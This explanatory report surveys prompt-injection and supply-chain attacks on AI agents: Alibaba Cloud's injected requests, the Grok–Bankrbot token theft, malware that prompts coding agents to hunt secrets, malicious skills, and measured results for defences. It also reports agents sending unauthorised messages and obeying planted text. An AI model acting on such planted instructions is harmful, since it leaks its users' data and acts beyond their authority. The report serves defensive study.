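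Employers also plant instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found application forms with hidden requests that only a machine would follow, which let the employer spot applicants who had left the form to an AI agent. Unit 42 counts CVs and academic reviews among the low-impact uses of the technique. The financial loss is small in most cases, but the impact may not be low for an honest candidate who loses a job to someone with a doctored CV and has no way to find out.

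### Alibaba Cloud's requests to its customers' agents

The planted text discussed so far came from strangers, but in December 2026 a developer found similar text in replies from Alibaba Cloud, the computing division of the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer was using its official tool, which lets customers manage their rented servers and databases by typed commands. Many customers now have an AI agent run the tool. After about an hour of normal use, the developer's requests began to fail, and some of the error messages contained a long passage in English addressed to the agent.

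The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the passage, including the user's login name, an email address, the computer's public internet address and the location of the project's code, as well as the agent's model, task, operating instructions and available tools. None of this was necessary for the developer's requests.

Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the messages on 2 December. It said that very frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered its abuse protection, which blocked the requests and asked for details of the environment the agent was running in. The company said it was trying to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop delivering them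 as prompts.

The company's explanation is believable but incomplete. Cloud companies do face automated abuse, and the thousands of website operators who try to unmask AI visitors have a similar aim. But detecting an AI visitor requires only a harmless response, and Alibaba Cloud asked the customer's agent, rather than the customer, for information about the customer's computer and work. An agent that complied would have been serving Alibaba Cloud without its user's knowledge, which meets the definition of an attack on an AI system, whatever the motive.

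The developer supplied nothing, there is no public evidence that any other agent did, and the company has not said whether it received any data. The case is therefore an attempt seen in the wild, though unusually the sender has admitted it. The company blamed a high rate of requests, yet the developer could get the passage with a single request if it carried the official tool's exact identifier, although the earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the developer's account. One other person tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not, so it is unclear how many customers were affected.

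The developer also checked whether someone had tampered with the connection, and found that the messages arrived with Alibaba Cloud's valid security certificate. A certificate proves who sent a message, but not that its contents are safe. Telling an agent to trust only well-known services would not have protected a user here.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell products for indirect prompt injection. In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint described advertisements for them on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* lists programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for a victim's AI assistant. The sellers also planned to use online adverts. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the findings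 that August, but it relies on Proofpoint and is not independent evidence.

Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because some calendars add them automatically, before the recipient accepts them. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read the attacker's text without the victim doing anything. The invitations can also get past conventional malware scanners, which look for harmful code, because the instructions are written in ordinary English.

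An advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell a tool. The tool may have no buyers, and it may not work, since criminals also cheat one another. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that assistants would process the instructions in one of the PDF files as the seller intended. It also says that most reporting on indirect prompt injection still comes from research and speculation rather than observed attacks.

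Proofpoint says criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people works so well. The prices support this. A scammer who collected $3 at a time, like the one Zscaler found, would need 50 payments a month to cover the cheapest subscription. Stealing a company's financial files could pay far more, but the attacker would have to find a company whose assistant can both read those files and send them out.

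### One borderline theft

Excluding coding agents, which also read instruction files and bug reports from strangers, only one publicly confirmed theft comes close to indirect prompt injection. It is the $200,000 token transfer in the AI Incident Database, which involved two AI systems. If the definition requires an innocent user whose assistant reads planted text, that case does not qualify and no confirmed thefts remain.

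In May 2026 someone posted a message in Morse code to Grok on the social network X. Grok's public reply contained an instruction to transfer tokens, and Bankrbot, an automated trading agent that accepts commands through X, carried it out. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records a loss of 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000. Accounts differ on whether most or all of the money later came back.

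The thief could take the tokens because anything Grok posted on X could count as an order to spend from its wallet. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr, the service behind the trading agent, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. A membership token in Grok's wallet had apparently widened the wallet's power to make transfers.

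The thief wrote to Grok openly, so the first step was direct prompt injection. Bankrbot then received its instruction from Grok, an account whose commands it accepted, and could not detect that a stranger had supplied the words. This second step resembles an injection through a web page or email. The case is borderline because nobody had asked either system for help and the thief was present throughout.

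The true number of thefts could be higher, because the searches of the public web could find planted instructions but not the agents that obeyed them. Data thefts would be especially easy to miss, because a company still has its document after an assistant sends a copy to a stranger, whereas stolen tokens disappear from their owner's wallet.

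## Tampered plug-ins, packages and coding assistants

Confirmed thefts involving coding agents, which write, test and run software for their users, are much easier to find than those involving assistants that read email or web pages. In most of the coding-agent cases, the attackers tampered with software that developers chose to install rather than fooling a model with hidden text. Criminals were using this method long before language models existed.

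### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent usually runs on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions. It can read and change files, run commands, install software and connect to the internet. That computer often holds passwords and access keys (codes that let a program log in without a person) for the employer's source code, cloud servers and customer data. An attacker who controls the agent can reach most of this, and may also be able to add malicious code to the developer's next release and attack customers through it.

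Developers also install a lot of code written by strangers. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Developers who use coding agents also install extensions, plug-ins and skills. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) argues that developers should treat an agent as untrusted code, because it loads all this material and can act on it with little human review.

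The known attacks follow three patterns. Attackers distribute a tampered copy of an AI tool, spread ordinary malware that uses an AI tool already on the victim's machine, or publish a malicious add-on for people to install.

### Amazon Q, Cline and LiteLLM

In July 2025 someone planted malicious code in Amazon Q, an extension that adds an AI assistant to Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add the code to the extension's public source code repository. Amazon's release system then automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

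Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker intended to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the planted code was supposed to do this by calling Amazon Q's command-line program, but a syntax error made the call fail. This was a confirmed attack on Amazon's publishing process, but AWS found that the code had changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0.

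An attack on Cline, another coding assistant, did reach users' machines. In December 2025 the company set up a bot that used Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone could file a report, and the bot could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that a stranger could therefore plant instructions in a report and, by exploiting further weaknesses, reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

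Researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm. On 17 February an outsider used the surviving credential to publish a false update to Cline's command-line program. The update was available for about eight hours, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads.

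The false update installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, without asking users. Cline said that OpenClaw was legitimate software that posed no security risk and that no user data had leaked. This slightly understates the problem, because an unrequested agent that can act on a user's computer gives attackers one more thing to exploit. The outsider could just as easily have installed something worse, such as a password stealer. Cline has since eliminated its long-lived npm credentials and now links each release to a verifiable record of the code it was built from.

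LiteLLM is a package that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, and PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that the malware searched for access keys, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and could spread to other machines. There may still have been many victims, because companies' automated systems can fetch a new version within minutes.

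LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. According to the security company Integrity360, an autonomous AI bot called "hackerbot-claw" stole a privileged token from Trivy's repository in late February. In March a criminal group, TeamPCP, used access left over from that breach to distribute a version of the scanner that stole credentials, including the one LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. Although an AI bot stole the token, no step in this account required the attackers to deceive a model.

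LiteLLM worked with PyPI to delete both versions the same day. Its staff and an outside firm checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. Customers who ran the company's official prepackaged copy were not affected, because that copy specifies the exact version of every component and did not fetch the malicious release.

### The false Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, could download a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace. The copy was available for about 11 hours. The attacker had put it directly into the marketplace's cache, which stores copies of extensions for quick download. Anthropic had not published it, and it was never in the public registry that supplies the marketplace's extensions.

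According to Cursor's *Security notice*, issued the same day, the extension sent the attacker details of the user and computer, then tried to open a backdoor. This attempt usually failed because it needed administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines. Even then, the extension left behind the attacker's login key and programs that kept retrying the connection. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough and published clean-up tools.

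According to the notice, 5,000 people or fewer were affected. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* described 5,000 as the most who had "potentially received" the tampered copy. The later wording is more careful, and the number of computers the attacker could have entered is probably much smaller. The attack is still confirmed, and the working extension collected real users' details.

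The attacker reached the marketplace through old records of AI agent sessions that Cursor had permission to use for training. Cursor had shared such records with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, and the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into business software that Cursor used, which held customer support data, archived source code and more credentials. One of the stolen credentials gave access to the marketplace's cache.

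Session records are a fairly new kind of target. Even a careful developer may let an agent read a file that contains a password, which then stays in the record for as long as the record exists. Cursor estimates that the leaked records exposed the keys of less than 0.01% of its customers, but those keys were enough to start the chain of break-ins.

Cursor traces the start of the incident to Fireworks, though it accepts that it had stored and shared the data and issued the key. It moved its work away from Fireworks, replaced credentials throughout its internal systems and hired outside investigators. It last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and blocked it.

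### Nx and malware that asks an AI for help

The best-documented damage came from malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing software that isn't itself an AI product. Nx was downloaded 4.6 million times a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen credential to publish the malicious versions on npm, where they stayed up for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025).

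The malware stole passwords and keys by conventional means. It also checked whether the victim had a coding tool from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and if so, instructed that tool to search for more sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites a researcher who sees this as a development of "living off the land", the old practice of misusing trusted programs already on a machine. The planted code in Amazon Q had a similar design, so that case partly fits this pattern.

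*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that helped victims, reports that the malware exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users by posting them on public pages in the victims' own GitHub accounts. Researchers confirmed that over 2,000 of the leaked secrets were genuine. Attackers then used stolen keys to make public more than 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of them organisations. In a later wave, they used two compromised users' accounts to publish over 500 repositories from a single organisation.

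GitHub removed the public pages, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub keys still worked more than a day later. A mass cancellation had cut that share to about 5% by the evening of 30 August. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most had not known they were affected.

At least one victim fared much worse. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud systems in under 72 hours. SC Media's *Nx npm supply chain hack weaponized to breach cloud environment* links this intrusion to keys stolen in the Nx attack.

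The AI tools added little to what the attackers stole. Wiz found that about half the victims had such a tool, and many of those tools lacked valid credentials or were otherwise misconfigured. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its searches failed because its default settings limited which folders it could read. Many other searches returned only Nx's own harmless files. The attackers reworded their request during the attack, and one new version made refusals more likely.

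Overall, the AI tools delivered data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files they helped steal contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets, less than 5% of the total of over 2,000, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same victims. Google Cloud calls the AI-assisted part of its case "attempted", which fits these numbers. A newer agent might search more skilfully or refuse more often, so the August 2025 result is a weak guide to what would happen now.

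Criminals have since tried other ways to use the AI tools they find. Trent describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family that alters an AI tool's settings so that the malware starts when the tool does. Removing the infected package may not remove the altered settings.

Trent also summarises a September 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, about an intruder who took over an active coding-assistant session at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, which stole keys and source code once it was on the system. The intruder then released a Shai-Hulud worm that spread through about 100 of the company's repositories. Trent does not explain how the intruder took over the session, so it is unclear whether they misled the model or just controlled the account.

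### Malicious connectors and skills

Many AI assistants connect to other software through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), using connectors known as MCP servers. In 2025 a developer published an MCP server on npm, without Postmark's involvement, that let assistants send messages through the Postmark email service. The first 15 versions of the package, named postmark-mcp, worked as advertised. The next version, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, secretly sent a copy of every email to the developer's server.

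The security company Koi discovered the change and estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were stolen from 300 organisations. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and assumed that each of those belonged to a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. If only 5% of downloads were in use, the same method would give 75 organisations and at most 3,750 emails a day. Elsewhere in the same article, Koi treats all 1,500 downloads as compromised.

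Postmark accepts that the package stole users' emails, so the attack is confirmed, but its size is unknown. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail, and both Koi and Postmark advised users to remove them and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

Skills are easier to produce than connectors because a malicious skill may consist mostly of ordinary prose. In early 2026, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers put large numbers of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. Trent reports that the skills directed agents to download and run a program that stole browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. OpenClaw's developers responded by having a malware-checking service scan the marketplace. This helps against known malicious files, but Trent notes that conventional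 scanners often miss instructions written in plain language.

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary widely. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13.4% of skills had at least one critical problem. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%, and a single attacker was responsible for more than half of those. Snyk's figure includes careless mistakes, such as a password left in a file, while the lower figure counts only skills that researchers could show were deliberately harmful. Neither figure measures how many people installed the skills.

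### 1.7 million installs

In August 2026 the security firm Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers had copied popular skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had many installs. Then they added instructions for the agent to collect the user's keys and passwords and send them out. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs.

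Zenity could not say how many people had fallen victim, and it stressed that the 1.7 million figure did not count unique users. One person may install a skill on several machines, and automated systems may reinstall it each time they run. Some installs will also date from before the skill became harmful, and those copies became dangerous only if they later updated. Even with the harmful version, a theft required the agent to use the skill, follow its instructions and find something worth taking.

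The Nx attack gives a rough idea of how far downloads can exceed the number of people harmed. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, so it would normally have had about 137,000 in five hours. The malware publicly exposed secrets from about 1,700 users, a little over 1% of that number. The true share harmed could be higher, because the malware may have run on other machines without publishing anything, but many downloads would also have been of older, clean versions. The ratio can't be applied to skills, which spread and update differently.

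The skills.sh campaign has no known victim, so it counts as an attempt seen in the wild, though it was large and carefully prepared. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be reserving for future attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it, as with postmark-mcp.

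### Plugin4Shell and the forged clicks

Researchers have shown that an add-on can be dangerous even when the user or marketplace has been careful. In September 2026 the firm AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Marketplaces try to protect users by approving one version of a plug-in. All four agents requested the approved version but did not check that they had received it, as Trent explains. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could therefore substitute different code.

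Claude Code and Codex updated plug-ins automatically by default, so an update could have made a harmless plug-in malicious without the user doing anything. AIR told the companies about the problem in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their products. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. This was a demonstration, and a real attacker would first have needed to create a plug-in that people wanted or gain control of someone else's.

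A second demonstration involved Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in a user's browser. Manifold Security found that the extension started any of nine built-in tasks after a click without checking that a person had clicked (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another extension in the same browser could forge the click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for people who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

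Constantin groups this with three other attacks on agents during the same ten days in July and argues that they share one flaw. The forged click has less to do with language than this grouping suggests. Claude received what looked like a genuine request from its user because the ordinary software in front of it had not checked whether the click was real. Meta's support assistant had a similar problem when it sent password-reset links to strangers.

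### How much difference AI made

Supply-chain attacks were common before coding agents. In 2018, for example, someone took over a popular npm package called event-stream and added code to steal bitcoin. The attacks on LiteLLM and Cursor's marketplace used the same basic method on newer products, and neither depended on a model making a mistake. The postmark-mcp attack didn't either, because its hidden line of code would also have copied emails sent by a conventional program.

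Among the criminal cases, only Cline's appears to have started with a model following instructions in a stranger's text. Cline describes what the flaw made possible, but not exactly how the outsider obtained the credential. It also says that none of the individual techniques was new, and that the credential remained usable because someone mistakenly deleted the wrong token.

The Amazon Q and Nx attacks are different because the malicious code was already running on the victim's machine and sent prompts to the AI tool as if they came from the user. Perfectly separating instructions from fetched material would not have exposed these attacks. A model could have refused only because the request itself was suspicious, as Claude sometimes did with Nx. Malicious skills raise the same difficulty because a skill is supposed to contain instructions and the user has chosen to install it, so the agent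 is expected to follow it.

AI made a larger difference to what attackers could reach and how they could hide. With agents, attackers could target session records full of credentials, use new marketplaces with little vetting, and write malware in prose. Models also generate names of packages that do not exist, and criminals can register packages under those names and wait for an agent to install them. Trent cites research that documents many such names, which shows that the opportunity exists but does not document a theft.

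These attacks were still a small part of ordinary cybercrime in late 2025. Google Cloud reports that attackers got in through tampered software packages of any kind in 3% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated in the second half of that year. They got in through phone calls impersonating someone else in 17% of cases, and through stolen credentials in 21%. The categories overlap, since a key stolen through a tampered package can be used months later as a stolen credential. The figures predate the Cline, LiteLLM and Cursor attacks.

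## How well defences protect agents from being hijacked

Developers use five main methods to stop strangers' text from taking over an agent. They train the model to ignore planted instructions, screen what it reads, keep trusted and untrusted content apart, limit what the agent can do, and require a person's approval before it does anything important. Each method stops some attacks but can make the agent slower, less capable or less convenient. Training and screening only lower the chance that an attack works, while limits on the agent's access also reduce the damage when one does. Neither training nor screening helps against a software package that has been tampered with, because its code runs regardless of the model's output.

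### Training the model

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model, keeps the attacks that work and trains the model to finish the user's task in spite of them. Finding attacks by hand is slow, so OpenAI built a model to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already "saturated" the common tests, scoring too well for the tests to measure further progress.

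Training protects agents well against plain commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 935 such attacks in a simulated workplace on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With no protection beyond the model's training, 0.2% of the attacks succeeded.

But training a model to resist hijacking can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models this way. One of them, Llama-8B, completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before the training and between 15.5% and 29.9% after it, depending on the training method and data. A model can learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished.

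Training a model to resist injection can also make it less likely to report planted instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, asked two versions of a larger Llama model to summarise emails and report anything suspicious. Neither version obeyed the planted instructions, but the original reported 89.8% of them, while the version trained to resist injection reported only 54.6%.

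### When more examples gave a weaker defence

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training a model on a larger collection of attacks can leave it easier to hijack than training it on a smaller one. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The most successful kind hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

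He and colleagues think that once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps repeating the trick in new words, so the model may train on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learn little about the rest.

The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. The tools also differ in more than the number of attacks they find, so the study doesn't show that adding examples to a collection is harmful. It does show that the number of successful attacks a developer finds is a poor measure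 of how well it has trained its model.

The researchers' own system rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user. After this training, attackers who had about 250 tries at each of the same 40 tasks succeeded on at most 10% of the tasks against each of three models. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so making a model more resistant doesn't always make it less useful.

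### Screening what the agent reads

A screening tool is a classifier that checks emails, web pages or descriptions of tools before the model acts on them. Like a spam filter, it can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and one detector, DataSentinel, has done both. In *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), it flagged between 85.5% and 100% of the harmless tool descriptions in three collections. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), it classified all 100 malicious descriptions as safe. The studies used different material and perhaps different settings, but either result would make the detector useless for screening tool descriptions.

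Another detector in *Log-To-Leak* caught 91% of the malicious descriptions but also rejected most of the harmless ones. Five other detectors in *Subverting Tool Arguments* flagged at most 1.3% of the harmless descriptions in any collection. However, a detector that raises few false alarms may also miss attacks. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 34.9% of the 935 planted commands.

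Real attacks are rare, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one web page in 124,000. At that frequency, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every page that contained planted instructions.

Screening is weakest when the attacker's text looks like normal business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prepared 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause, in which the sender of one email claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart. The test was hard on tools designed to spot commands, such as Prompt Guard, but no tool can determine from the email alone what the user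 has authorised.

### Keeping trusted and untrusted content apart

A developer can mark outside material to show the model where it came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for isolating untrusted input. The model still reads the outside material and may follow instructions in it.

A stricter design uses two models. One reads the outside material but has no tools, so it cannot carry out a planted command. The other chooses the actions without reading that material.

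The second model still needs facts from the first, and an attacker can corrupt those. In July 2026 Choi and colleagues published a study of attacks on metadata, the details that software attaches to content, such as who sent a message. The attacks, which contained no commands, made the agent mistake an outsider's text for trusted metadata, so it carried on with the user's task using false information. The agent that had fallen for 0.2% of planted commands fell for 49.1% of 108 such attacks. The researchers also demonstrated attacks of this type on live products, including Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged their reports.

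Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks, and 25.0% succeeded against a two-model design. For some of the defences, Choi and colleagues also give the share of ordinary tasks that the agent could still complete:

| Defence added to the agent | Metadata attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable labels on genuine data | 28.7% | 83.3% |
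| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of untrusted data | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking labels all data that comes from outside, carries the labels through each later step and blocks actions that depend on labelled data in ways the rules forbid. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. A company whose agent handles the same type of invoice all day could probably write rules that permit what it needs, but a general assistant that has to act on all sorts of email would lose much more of its usefulness. A looser version of the same system let 23.1% of the attacks through, which Choi and colleagues traced to a programming mistake.

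### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege works even if the model doesn't notice an attack, because an agent that cannot send information out cannot leak it the way Microsoft's Copilot did in the EchoLeak demonstration. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules about which tools Google's assistant may use together and how it handles web addresses. Engineers can change these rules much faster than they can retrain a model.

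However, someone has to write the rules and foresee what the agent will need. The rules in the table still let through 22.2% of the attacks because they did not always restrict the detail the attacker had falsified. For example, if the rules let an agent pay any supplier, an attacker can still trick it into paying a fake one.

Instructing a model to stay within a limit is easier than enforcing the limit in software, but less reliable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads that mixed an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also told the agents that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude but only to 12% for GPT-5.2. Software that held every outside message until the user approved it would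 have stopped the remaining unauthorised messages too.

### Asking a person first

Human approval suits actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions. It takes time, and people who see dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

Approval can also fail even when people read the request, because the explanation may come from the agent that the attacker has deceived. In one demonstration by Choi and colleagues, three coding agents asked the user for permission before accepting malicious code, but their stated reasoning made the code look safe. A separate automatic checker referred 14 of the 108 metadata attacks to a human and gave the right reason for only one. A developer who inspected the code independently could have caught the attack, but the agent was supposed to save them that work. Approval is more reliable when it uses a channel the attacker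 can't reach, as two-factor authentication did in the Instagram takeovers.

Some products are starting to ask users for approval less often. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that since mid-August 2026 Claude Code has by default used an automatic safety check instead of asking for permission. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then demonstrated a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be correct because the firm tested 72 particular scenarios, while Rehberger was free to devise another.

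### How leading models score

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, some from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures below date from late 2025 to July 2026 and come from the technology news site VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
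|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a desktop computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios that involved a web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released that September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic sells for quick, repetitive work.

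In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's October figures for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, were 0.01% and 2.87%, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

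Gray Swan also organised a large public competition, with 464 participants (Dziemian, 2026). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The test was not wholly independent, because staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark that includes one, which suggests that the model is hard to attack but not immune.

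These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the attacks, products and number of attempts differ. When VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in mid-2026, it found success rates for repeated attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. Anthropic's numbers look the most alarming partly because it disclosed more.

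### One attempt and a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is 1%, and about a 10% chance if *p* is 0.1%. To keep the attacker's chance at 10% over 1,000 attempts, a developer would need to reduce *p* to about 0.01%.

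Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. From the single-attempt success rate of 4.7% against Opus 4.5, it predicts 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one. In the extreme case, an attack that always works on 5% of tasks and never on the rest has a 5% success rate whether it is tried once or 100 times.

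An attacker who learns from failure does better than the formula predicts. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study, ordinary emails containing false claims of authority got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message 0.67% of the time. The researchers then had another model write emails for 150 scenarios and revise them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. The attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with the 26% the formula predicts. Most of the gain came from better writing, since the model's first email already worked 61.4% of the time.

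The best of these emails also worked on models other than the ones they were written for, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker can therefore practise on one model in private and email the real target only once. Blocking a sender after several failures doesn't help against that, or against someone who sends a single email to each of 10,000 people. At a success rate of 0.1%, that sender could expect about ten successes.

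### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Several organisations doubt that anyone can eliminate prompt injection in current designs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish, writing for Google, says indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

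The usual explanation for prompt injection, which *SPA* (2026) also gives, is that agents receive instructions and data through the same channel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing AI agents in healthcare, concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug. On this view, a future model that received instructions and data separately might avoid the problem.

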